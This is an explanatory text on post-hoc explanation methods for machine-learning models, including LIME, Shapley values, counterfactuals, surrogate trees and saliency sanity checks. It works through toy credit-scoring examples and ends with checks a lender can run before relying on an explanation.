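Some explainers need only query access, which is the ability to send records to the model and get predictions back. Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol note in *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design* that post-hoc explanation is the only option when people can access a system only through its inputs and outputs. A lender that buys its credit scores from another company is often in this position.

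Explainers that don't use a model's internals are called model-agnostic. *Methods Overview* describes the steps they share: take some data, alter it, get the model's predictions for the altered records and summarise the results. The lender can therefore replace boosted trees with a neural network and keep the same explainer.

### LIME fits a line around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain one prediction, LIME creates altered versions of the record, often thousands of them, and gets the black box's prediction for each. It then gives each version a weight that shrinks with distance from the original:

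weight = exp(−distance² / width²)

Finally, LIME fits a linear model that minimises the weighted squared difference from the black box's predictions. The user sets the maximum number of features, and LIME picks the features with lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

This example applies LIME to the toy applicant with high debt and missed payments. It uses log-odds instead of LIME's usual probabilities because they are easier to compare with the black box's formula, −2 + D + M + 2DM. It assumes that the width is 1 and that LIME samples each of the four possible records equally often.

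| High debt (D) | Missed payments (M) | Black-box score | Weight | LIME's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.86 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.37 | −0.61 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.37 | −0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.14 | −3.07 |

The fitted line is −3.07 + 2.46D + 2.46M. It explains 94% of the weighted variance in the black box's scores, although it has no interaction term. It gives the applicant a score of 1.86 instead of 2, because LIME doesn't force the line to pass through the prediction it explains.

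The coefficient of 2.46 depends on the width. It would be 2.96 with a width of 0.5 and 2.12 with a width of 2. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficient approaches 3, the exact effect of removing high debt from this applicant's record. As the neighbourhood grows, it approaches 2, the coefficient in the additive fit to all four groups.

The usual Python software sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. *LIME*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, finds no justification for the 0.75 and no good general method for choosing a width. In one example with a single feature, changing the width reverses the direction of the effect. Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* considers the choice especially critical for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the coefficients depend on the algorithm's settings even when the number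 of samples is very large, so taking more samples does not remove the problem.

For tables, the software draws each feature separately from a normal distribution centred on the training average. The altered records can therefore contain improbable combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of mortgage payments.

LIME creates versions of a text by deleting words. *LIME* gives the example of a spam filter and the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)". The filter gave a 99% probability of spam to the versions that contained "channel!" and 17% to those that did not, so "channel!" received a large coefficient and the other words zero. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels.

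Such explanations can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that some of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

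### Shapley values by hand

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In machine learning, the players are the applicant's feature values, and the payout is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over every subset S of the features other than j. The value v(S) is the average score when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature j is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

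For the toy lender, v(S) is the black box's score averaged over the possible values of the unknown features, with the known features fixed at the applicant's values. All four combinations of feature values are equally common, so each unknown feature is 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

| Known features | Applicant with high debt and missed payments | Applicant with high debt and a clean record |
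|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Debt only | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 |
| Payment record only | (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 | (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5 |
| Both | 2 | −1 |

For the applicant with both problems, if debt becomes known first, the average score rises from −0.5 to 0.5, a change of 1. If the payment record is already known, adding debt raises the average from 0.5 to 2, a change of 1.5. The two orders count equally, so the Shapley value of debt is the average of the two changes, 1.25. By symmetry, missed payments also get 1.25. The two values add up to 2.5, the difference between this applicant's score of 2 and the overall average of −0.5.

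For the applicant with a clean record, the two changes for debt are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The changes for the payment record are −1 and −1.5, which average −1.25. The two averages sum to −0.5, and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the applicant's score.

*Shapley Values*, also from Molnar's textbook, lists four properties and notes that only Shapley values have all four. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They give equal credit to features that contribute equally, and none to features that never change the prediction. When a model is a sum of other models, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. These properties are good reasons to divide credit this way, but Shapley values don't answer every question about a feature.

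Removing the debt of the applicant whose explanation reads "high debt: +1.25" would lower the score by 3, from 2 to −1, although a loan officer might expect it to fall by 1.25. For the applicant with a clean record, the Shapley value of debt is 0.75, but removing the debt lowers the score by 1. The numbers differ because the Shapley value compares high debt with a typical applicant's debt and averages over cases in which the payment record is unknown, while removing the debt compares high debt with low debt for an applicant whose payment record is already fixed. *Shapley Values* warns against reading the value as the effect of removing a feature, and notes that a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the prediction.

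### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of subsets grows from four with two features to more than a million with 20. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and KernelSHAP, which turns the calculation into a regression much like LIME's. KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to the values v(S), with one yes/no input per feature that records whether the feature is known. It weights each subset according to the number of known features, using the same weighting formula as ShapPFN's consistency loss. With ten features, a subset with one known feature has about 70 times the weight of a subset with five. The weighting formula divides by zero for the empty and full subsets, so KernelSHAP treats their weights as infinite, which forces the linear formula to match the average score and the applicant's score exactly.

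For the toy applicant with both problems, contributions of 1 each would fit the two one-feature subsets best, but they have to add up to 2.5. The regression divides the remaining 0.5 equally and gives 1.25 each, as in the hand calculation.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general procedure that fits a simple function to a model near one input. LIME's weights depend on a width that somebody has to choose, while Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP's weights from the properties they wanted the result to have. When there are many features, KernelSHAP uses a sample of feature subsets instead of all of them. For boosted trees and random forests, TreeSHAP avoids this sampling by calculating SHAP values directly from the trees' branches.

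### Choices that change the Shapley values

Every Shapley value depends on the background data, the records that supply values for the unknown features. The table compares three backgrounds for the same toy applicant, who has high debt and missed payments.

| Background | Average score | High debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Applicants with neither problem | −2 | 2 | 2 |
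| Applicants with high debt | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. High debt gets 0 in the last row because it can't explain why this applicant scores above other people with high debt. *Shapley Values* shows the same effect in a model that predicts the sex of penguins. One male's prediction depended most on bill length when he was compared with all the penguins in the data, but most on body weight when he was compared with his own species. The lender should therefore state the comparison beside the numbers, for example "compared with applicants we approved last year".

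When features are correlated, the software must also choose how to draw the unknown ones. It can draw them independently of the known features, or conditionally, from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. Suppose 40% of applicants have both high debt and missed payments, 40% have neither, 10% have only high debt and 10% have only missed payments. The average score is then −0.2. For the applicant with high debt and no missed payments, independent draws give 0.6 to debt and −1.4 to the payment record, while conditional draws give 1.2 and −2. The contribution of debt doubles because most people with high debt have also missed payments, so learning about the debt alone raises the expected score much more.

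Conditional filling can even credit a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model's score were 2D. For an applicant with both missed payments and high debt, independent filling gives missed payments a credit of 0, while conditional filling gives them 0.3 because they make high debt more likely.

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier work between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". A lender that wants to know which columns its model uses should choose independent filling, even though this tests the model on some unrealistic records. Conditional filling is better for an analyst who wants to know what each feature reveals about the expected score.

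The name of the software doesn't tell readers whether a report's SHAP values are conditional or assume independent features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally, then assumed independence to make them easier to compute. According to lecture slides from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, KernelSHAP and similar tools use independent filling in practice. The difference can be large. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) studied measurements of abalone, a shellfish, whose features had an average correlation of 0.89. When used to estimate the conditional averages, independent filling had an error of 8.7, compared with 1.1 for the best conditional methods.

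The distinction also limits what outsiders can learn. Suppose debt and missed payments always occurred together. Each applicant would then get the same score from the model −2 + 4D as from −2 + 4M, but independent filling would give all the credit to debt in the first model and to missed payments in the second. Only someone who can query the models with altered records can tell them apart. ExplainerPFN, Fonseca and Stoyanovich's network, estimates attributions from a table of records and predictions alone. They say that it cannot recover any particular model's Shapley values and that it reports the attributions most probable given its training on artificial data.

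The precision of the explanation also depends on the number of samples. One common method estimates a feature's Shapley value by repeatedly drawing a random order of the features and a random background record, then measuring how much the feature changes the score. For the toy applicant with both problems, each draw for debt gives 0, 1 or 3, with an average of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The standard error is 0.14 after 100 draws, so two runs could easily give 1.1 and 1.4. It falls to 0.014 after 10,000 draws.

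LIME has sampling error too. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Molnar also reports getting different explanations when repeating the sampling. The lender can check this for its own model by running the explainer several times with different random seeds. If the order of the top features changes between runs, the explainer needs more samples.

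### The smallest change that flips the decision

An applicant refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to the score than about what change would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation describes such a change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer.

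To find the smallest change, the software leaves the model alone and searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, y′ is the score needed for approval, and d is the distance between the real and altered records. The software raises λ until the altered record's score is close enough to y′.

Suppose the toy lender rejects anyone whose probability of default exceeds 50%. An applicant with both problems has a probability of 88%, and removing either problem lowers it to 27%. This gives two equally small counterfactuals, and the lender should report both. With a threshold of 20%, neither change alone would be enough, and the only counterfactual would be to remove both problems.

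The definition of distance can decide the answer. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their own median. Dividing by it puts income and age on comparable scales, and adding up absolute differences favours changing a few features over changing many slightly. The formula needs an adjustment for yes/no features. If more than half of applicants share a value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the distance is undefined.

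Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, LSAT entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the software proposed a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum, and an exam score of 20.6. With the measure they recommend, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

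The same experiment also revealed racial bias in the network. For both Black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals for the same network left race unchanged. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is therefore no evidence that the model ignores that feature.

Anyone with query access can verify a counterfactual by running the altered record through the model. This makes it a more reliable basis for a refusal letter than an attribution. However, Wachter and colleagues' method treats features as if they could change separately, so it might propose a higher income with no change of job. A counterfactual also describes only the model. As with the curves of an additive model, a lower score does not prove that the applicant's real risk would fall.

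### Surrogate trees for the whole model

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time. A global surrogate, such as a small decision tree distilled from the black box, covers all cases. The lender should measure how often the tree and the black box agree on records it did not use to train the tree.

The black box can label as many new records as the lender generates, which helps with the lower branches of a tree, where few real records remain. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) used generated records to choose the splits and produced substantially more accurate trees than several alternative methods did. A tree they extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk revealed a causal problem, which a physician confirmed.

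A tree can agree closely with the black box and still use different features. If debt and missed payments nearly always occur together, a tree that checks only missed payments can match almost every decision of a model that uses only debt. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured similarity in both predictions and features used for 12 ways of simplifying a random forest. It used 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets, and found that no method was best for every purpose.

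One of the 12 methods picks the tree in the forest that is most similar to the others. In two simulations with numerical outcomes, it matched the forest's use of features best of the 12 but its predictions worst. In simulations with linear effects, linear models reproduced the forest's predictions well but used a different mix of features. A lender that wants a surrogate to show which features matter should therefore compare the surrogate's features with the black box's, for instance by changing one feature at a time and checking whether both models' predictions change.

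### Computing time

How long a post-hoc explanation takes depends mainly on how many queries it needs and how quickly the model answers each one. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME with 5,000 altered records on a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time, took about ten minutes.

Computing Shapley values can require far more queries. A model with 14 features has 16,384 subsets of features, and filling in the features missing from each subset with values from 150 background records would take almost 2.5 million altered records for a single applicant. KernelSHAP can reduce this number by sampling the subsets, but the answer is less precise.

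Each query to a tabular foundation model requires a lot of computation, because the network has to take the labelled table into account for every prediction. Sena and Azevedo used a small foundation model and 150 background records, and KernelSHAP took an average of 610 seconds to explain 50 cases. The time ranged from 3.5 seconds on a dataset about blood donors to 67 minutes on one about cars, with a median of just under two minutes, or a little over two seconds per case. All the datasets had few features, and a full-size foundation model would take longer. Networks that output their own Shapley values avoid this computation, but the lender would have to replace its predictor to use one.

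Foundation models can also speed up the explanation of other models. Olsen and Christensen used the foundation model TabPFN to estimate the averages that conditional Shapley values require. For each subset of features, TabPFN predicted the black box's output from those features alone. Most methods of this kind train a separate model for every subset, but TabPFN needs no training. On a version of the abalone data with eight features, it took about 4 minutes and was slightly more accurate than the previous best method, which took about 12 hours.

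Computation is still slow for larger tables. For 162 people in an income dataset with 14 features, TabPFN took about three days, while a slightly more accurate tree-based method took 35 days. This comparison favors TabPFN because it ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on an ordinary one. Using one pass through the network instead of averaging eight cut TabPFN's time to about 11 hours with almost no loss of accuracy. Independent filling took 70 minutes, but it estimates a different quantity when features are correlated.

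### Explainers that read a network's internals

Model-agnostic explainers work from the outside. If the lender has a neural network's weights, it can also use explainers that examine the calculation inside.

A gradient map, or saliency map, shows how quickly the network's score would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. Software calculates these rates for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, so a map takes little more time than a prediction. Because the rates describe only tiny changes, an important pixel can have a rate near zero when the score has levelled off, even though covering the whole object would change the prediction.

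A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Suppose the lender's network reads scanned bank statements and predicts default. The lender freezes the network, records its activity at one layer for many statements, and trains a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict from that activity whether the applicant rents or owns a home. If the probe succeeds on new statements, that layer contains information about home ownership. The network may not use that information, so the lender can remove the pattern the probe relies on and check whether the predictions of default change.

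A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts that nobody has specified in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's hidden state h from a large dictionary of patterns:

h ≈ b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a pattern, aᵢ is its strength, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number or total strength of active patterns, so only a few are active at once. Researchers then name each pattern by examining the inputs that activate it most. Steerling uses a similar sum, but it learned to make its predictions through its concepts, while a sparse autoencoder describes a network that learned without them. The description is incomplete, and researchers can measure what it misses by feeding the rebuilt state back into the network and checking how much the network's predictions get worse.

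These methods can reveal information that isn't in the lender's columns, such as a hidden signal for home ownership. But they require access to the model's internals, which sellers of credit scores rarely give, and they don't work on every kind of model. Boosted trees have no hidden states to probe, and their scores change in steps, so the slopes are zero almost everywhere. A lender that uses boosted trees would get more from TreeSHAP, which also reads the model's internals but explains the score using the lender's features.

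## Checking a post-hoc explanation before relying on it

A post-hoc explainer returns an explanation whether or not it describes the model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs consider this a structural limitation, because nobody trained the model to make the explanation valid. The lender therefore has to check how far it can rely on each explanation.

### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

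In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be a readable model with the same predictions, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that users can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

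The dilemma holds for a surrogate offered as a full account of a model. The toy surrogate −3 + 2D + 2M matches all the black box's decisions at a threshold of 50%, but it gives applicants with both problems a risk of 73%, while the black box gives them 88%. If the lender raised its threshold to 80%, the black box would still reject these applicants, but the surrogate would accept them. A lender that is happy with the surrogate's answers in every case should use the surrogate to make decisions instead of the black box.

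The 90% figure is a limited problem, because the lender can run both models on any applicant and discard the explanation when they disagree. Cases where the two models agree for different reasons are harder to notice. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, and then claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so it may not use race at all. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

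Her argument is weaker against answers to narrow questions. For an applicant with both problems, the statement "Without the missed payments, this applicant's risk would be 27%" is exactly true of the toy black box. One query confirms it, and the lender still needs the black box for everyone else. But the statement is incomplete, and readers may generalise from it. Removing missed payments cuts this applicant's risk by 61 percentage points, but cuts the risk by only 15 points for someone with low debt.

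LIME and SHAP can both answer some questions correctly, but experiments and proofs give good reasons to check their answers. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Rudin goes too far in calling tools like these ineffective and untrustworthy.

### Saliency maps that survived randomization

Rudin shows a photograph whose saliency maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained network at all.

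In one experiment, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and drew a new saliency map after each step. In another, it shuffled the training labels, trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the real labels.

Plain gradient maps changed a lot in both experiments. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using a trained model.

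Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its results depended on how the researchers compared the maps. People could still make out a bird in the map after several layers had random weights. But the signs of the map's values were scrambled, and when the comparison took them into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

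Yona and Greenfeld (2021) qualified these findings in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that when a picture shows a single digit on a blank background, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, as a correct map would. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network was unlikely to produce it. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for networks that had not learned the task.

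Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a useless method can pass a randomization check. A map of pure noise scores very well because it changes every time. They also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomized, because anything the early layers ignore remains irrelevant. When they covered parts of images and measured how the network's predictions changed, Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods that had outscored it on the randomization check.

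Both papers accept that an explanation must depend on the model. But they show that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods, and a single result from it should not decide whether to use a method.

### When explainers disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 usually ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They seldom compared the raw numbers, which are on different scales, but they worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy push a prediction towards refusing a loan in one explanation and away from refusal in another.

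The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of German loan applicants, which had 1,000 applicants and 20 features. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on the importance of large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

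In a separate study, 25 people had to choose between conflicting explanations. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and Gradient × Input only 7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity.

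Choosing an explanation by intuition is especially risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Someone looking for an error like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would tend to reject the explanation that revealed it.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the toy applicant with high debt and no missed payments, SHAP gives 0.75 to debt and −1.25 to missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope for each feature by the feature's value, gives 1 to debt and 0 to missed payments, so debt ranks first. Both calculations are exact, but SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while Gradient × Input always gives 0 to a feature whose value is 0. The lender should decide what it wants to know before it picks a method.

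*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them. This makes agreement less useful as a check, because training rewards it directly. The training also changes the model's weights, so the lender would have to measure the effect on accuracy, as with any jointly trained explainer.

### What an attribution leaves open

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the prediction minus the background average. They are also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with these properties can fail to reveal how a model responds to small changes.

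Suppose a lender's score for default depends only on income. An applicant who earns £30,000 has a score of 1, and two background applicants, who earn £20,000 and £40,000, have scores of 0. The Shapley value of income is then 1 − 0 = 1. Two very different models fit these facts:

| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| £25,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| £30,000 | 1 | 1 |
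| £35,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| £40,000 | 0 | 0 |

Earning £5,000 more would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B. The attribution is 1 in both, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would help. A graph of either model would show this immediately, which is an advantage of additive models that SHAP values don't preserve.

The theorem covers any rule that uses such an attribution to decide between two possible local behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first when that is present. Both are measured on the models that the rule handles worst. The theorem states that

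specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take any value in an interval around the applicant's value, and the background data must include values outside the neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions correctly identify each feature's effect.

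Since the theorem is about the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked how well the attributions predicted the direction of the output's change and its sensitivity to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. This is strong evidence against using SHAP to predict either direction or sensitivity in neural networks, but the experiments did not include boosted trees, which many lenders use.

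The alternative is to query the model directly. Suppose that L limits how fast the output can change, and the lender wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output when one feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, a simple test succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features need about 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. The scores of boosted trees change in jumps, so no such L exists and the guarantee does not apply. Direct queries still show the lender exactly how the model treats the records tested.

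### When an explanation is informative

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what an explanation reveals beyond the prediction. They start with all the models that the recipient considers possible and remove those that would have made a different prediction for this case. The explanation is informative if it rules out further patterns of predictions on some random samples of other cases. If it rules out none, the recipient has learned nothing certain from it about how the model treats other cases.

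The answer depends on how complex the model could be:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually gives the same decision) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
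| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or no smaller change would flip the decision |

These results assume that the features can vary continuously. The recipient also has to know the limit on the model's complexity, so a lender would have to state it with the explanation. Giving more explanations doesn't remove the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, as long as any anchors don't overlap. For counterfactuals, the guarantee that no smaller change would work is valuable, but most search software cannot give it.

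An informative explanation may still not be useful. Suppose the toy applicant with both problems knows only that the model uses two yes/no features. The lender reports a score of 2, an average score of −0.5 and a Shapley value of 1.25 for each problem. These numbers are informative because they rule out every model in which removing one problem helps more than removing the other. But they fit both the black box, with scores of −2, −1, −1 and 2, and another model with scores of −6, 1, 1 and 2. Removing the debt would reduce the risk to 27% in the black box, but only to 73% in the other model. The applicant therefore can't tell from these numbers whether paying off the debt would lead to approval.

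The limit on complexity can also be too loose to help. A boosted model with 500 trees of depth 3 is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 1,500. For trees of depth K, the proof that SHAP is informative uses samples of about 2ᴷ cases, which is about 8 for a depth of 3 but a number with more than 450 digits for a depth of 1,500.

However, the definition counts an explanation as uninformative if it excludes no behaviour, even if it makes one kind much more likely. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. Their result therefore matters most when someone needs a guarantee, for example to contest a refusal. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations look harmless.

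### Explanations as leads

Günther and colleagues accept that explainers are useful for debugging and exploring data, where people can test what an explanation suggests. For example, when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", the developers could delete the message headers and measure the accuracy again, losing only a little time if the explanation was wrong.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for science. Researchers often want to understand a disease or a material more than the model, and an approximate explanation can suggest a hypothesis to test. Oh compares such explanations to the simplified models scientists already use, and insists on the same empirical testing. The defence therefore does not cover a lender that sends an explanation to an applicant without testing it.

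*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can help doctors even when they do not reproduce the model's reasoning. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with saliency maps than with the black box alone. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule incorrect ones.

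However, Hatherley and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a model or made the combined decisions worse. A hospital would need to run its own trial before assuming that explanations will help its doctors. They also acknowledge that explanations may not reveal a model's reliance on accidental patterns. Developers should therefore investigate suspicious explanations without treating reassuring ones as proof that the model is sound.

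### Five checks

The lender should begin by writing down the question it wants the explanation to answer, because that determines what counts as a failure.

The lender can then measure fidelity on cases near the applicant that the explainer has not used. For the applicant with both problems, the toy LIME line, −3.07 + 2.46D + 2.46M, predicts that removing the debt would reduce the risk to 35%. The black box gives 27%. With a threshold of 50%, both figures lead to the same decision, but with a threshold of 30% the line gives the wrong one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) shows that measured faithfulness depends on which cases the tester draws, so the sample should include real applicants similar to this one. If the line and the black box agree on 190 of 200 such cases, fidelity is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage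 points. If fidelity is too low, the lender can fit the line to a smaller neighbourhood and test it again. SHAP values don't predict nearby cases, so the lender should instead test the conclusion it wants to draw, for instance by changing the top feature and rerunning the model.

The second check is whether the explanations are stable. The lender should first run the explainer several times on the same applicant to see whether it needs more samples. If the runs agree but two almost identical applicants get different explanations, the model itself may change sharply between them, and the lender should test this by querying the model on records in between.

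Retraining the model is a harder test of stability, and some rankings will fail it no matter how good the explainer is. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if debt (D) and missed payments (M) always occur together, the models −2 + 4D and −2 + 4M give the same outputs for real applicants. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. The lender should report such features as a group.

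Next, the lender should try a second method that measures the same thing. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP should give nearly the same values if they use the same background data and fill in unknown features the same way. If they don't, the likely causes are too few samples or a mistake in the settings. When LIME and SHAP disagree, they may be measuring different things, and the lender can settle the matter by changing the disputed feature and querying the model. Agreement is only modest evidence that an explanation is right, because both methods can have the same flaw, such as testing the model on unrealistic records.

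For the randomized control, the lender shuffles the repayment outcomes among past borrowers, retrains the model with the same settings, and explains the same applicants again. It should repeat this several times and compare the attributions, including their signs. If the explanations barely change, they do not depend on what the model learned about defaults, or the software may be explaining the wrong model. Passing this test proves little, especially for LIME and SHAP, because their explanations are computed from the model's outputs and normally change when those outputs do.

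The last check uses a planted feature whose effect the lender knows, like the paired photographs in Yona and Greenfeld's experiment. The lender adds two columns of random 0s and 1s to its records, then writes a few lines of code that add 1.5 points to the black box's score whenever the first column is 1. The second column has no effect on the score. With all applicants as the background, SHAP should give the first column 0.75 when it is 1 and −0.75 when it is 0, because the code adds an average of 0.75 points per applicant. LIME should give the first column a coefficient of about 1.5. Both methods should give the second column about 0.

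If the explainer misses the planted effect, the lender should find out why before trusting the explainer's results for real features. If the explainer detects the effect, the lender should repeat the test with a planted column that is correlated with debt, and with an effect that appears only alongside missed payments. Explainers are more likely to fail on these harder cases, which also more closely resemble real credit data.

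### When to change position

If an explanation still fails after the lender has fixed the settings, the remedy depends on what the lender wants to know. A lender that only wants to know whether one change would reverse a decision can query the black box directly. If staff need to understand how the model treats debt in general, more explanations of single cases won't give them certainty, and an additive model is the better choice for tabular data. For text or images, the lender can consider a concept bottleneck or a jointly trained explainer. Either would still need testing, because Madsen and colleagues observed in 2024 that many designs meant to be inherently interpretable later turned out to give unfaithful explanations.

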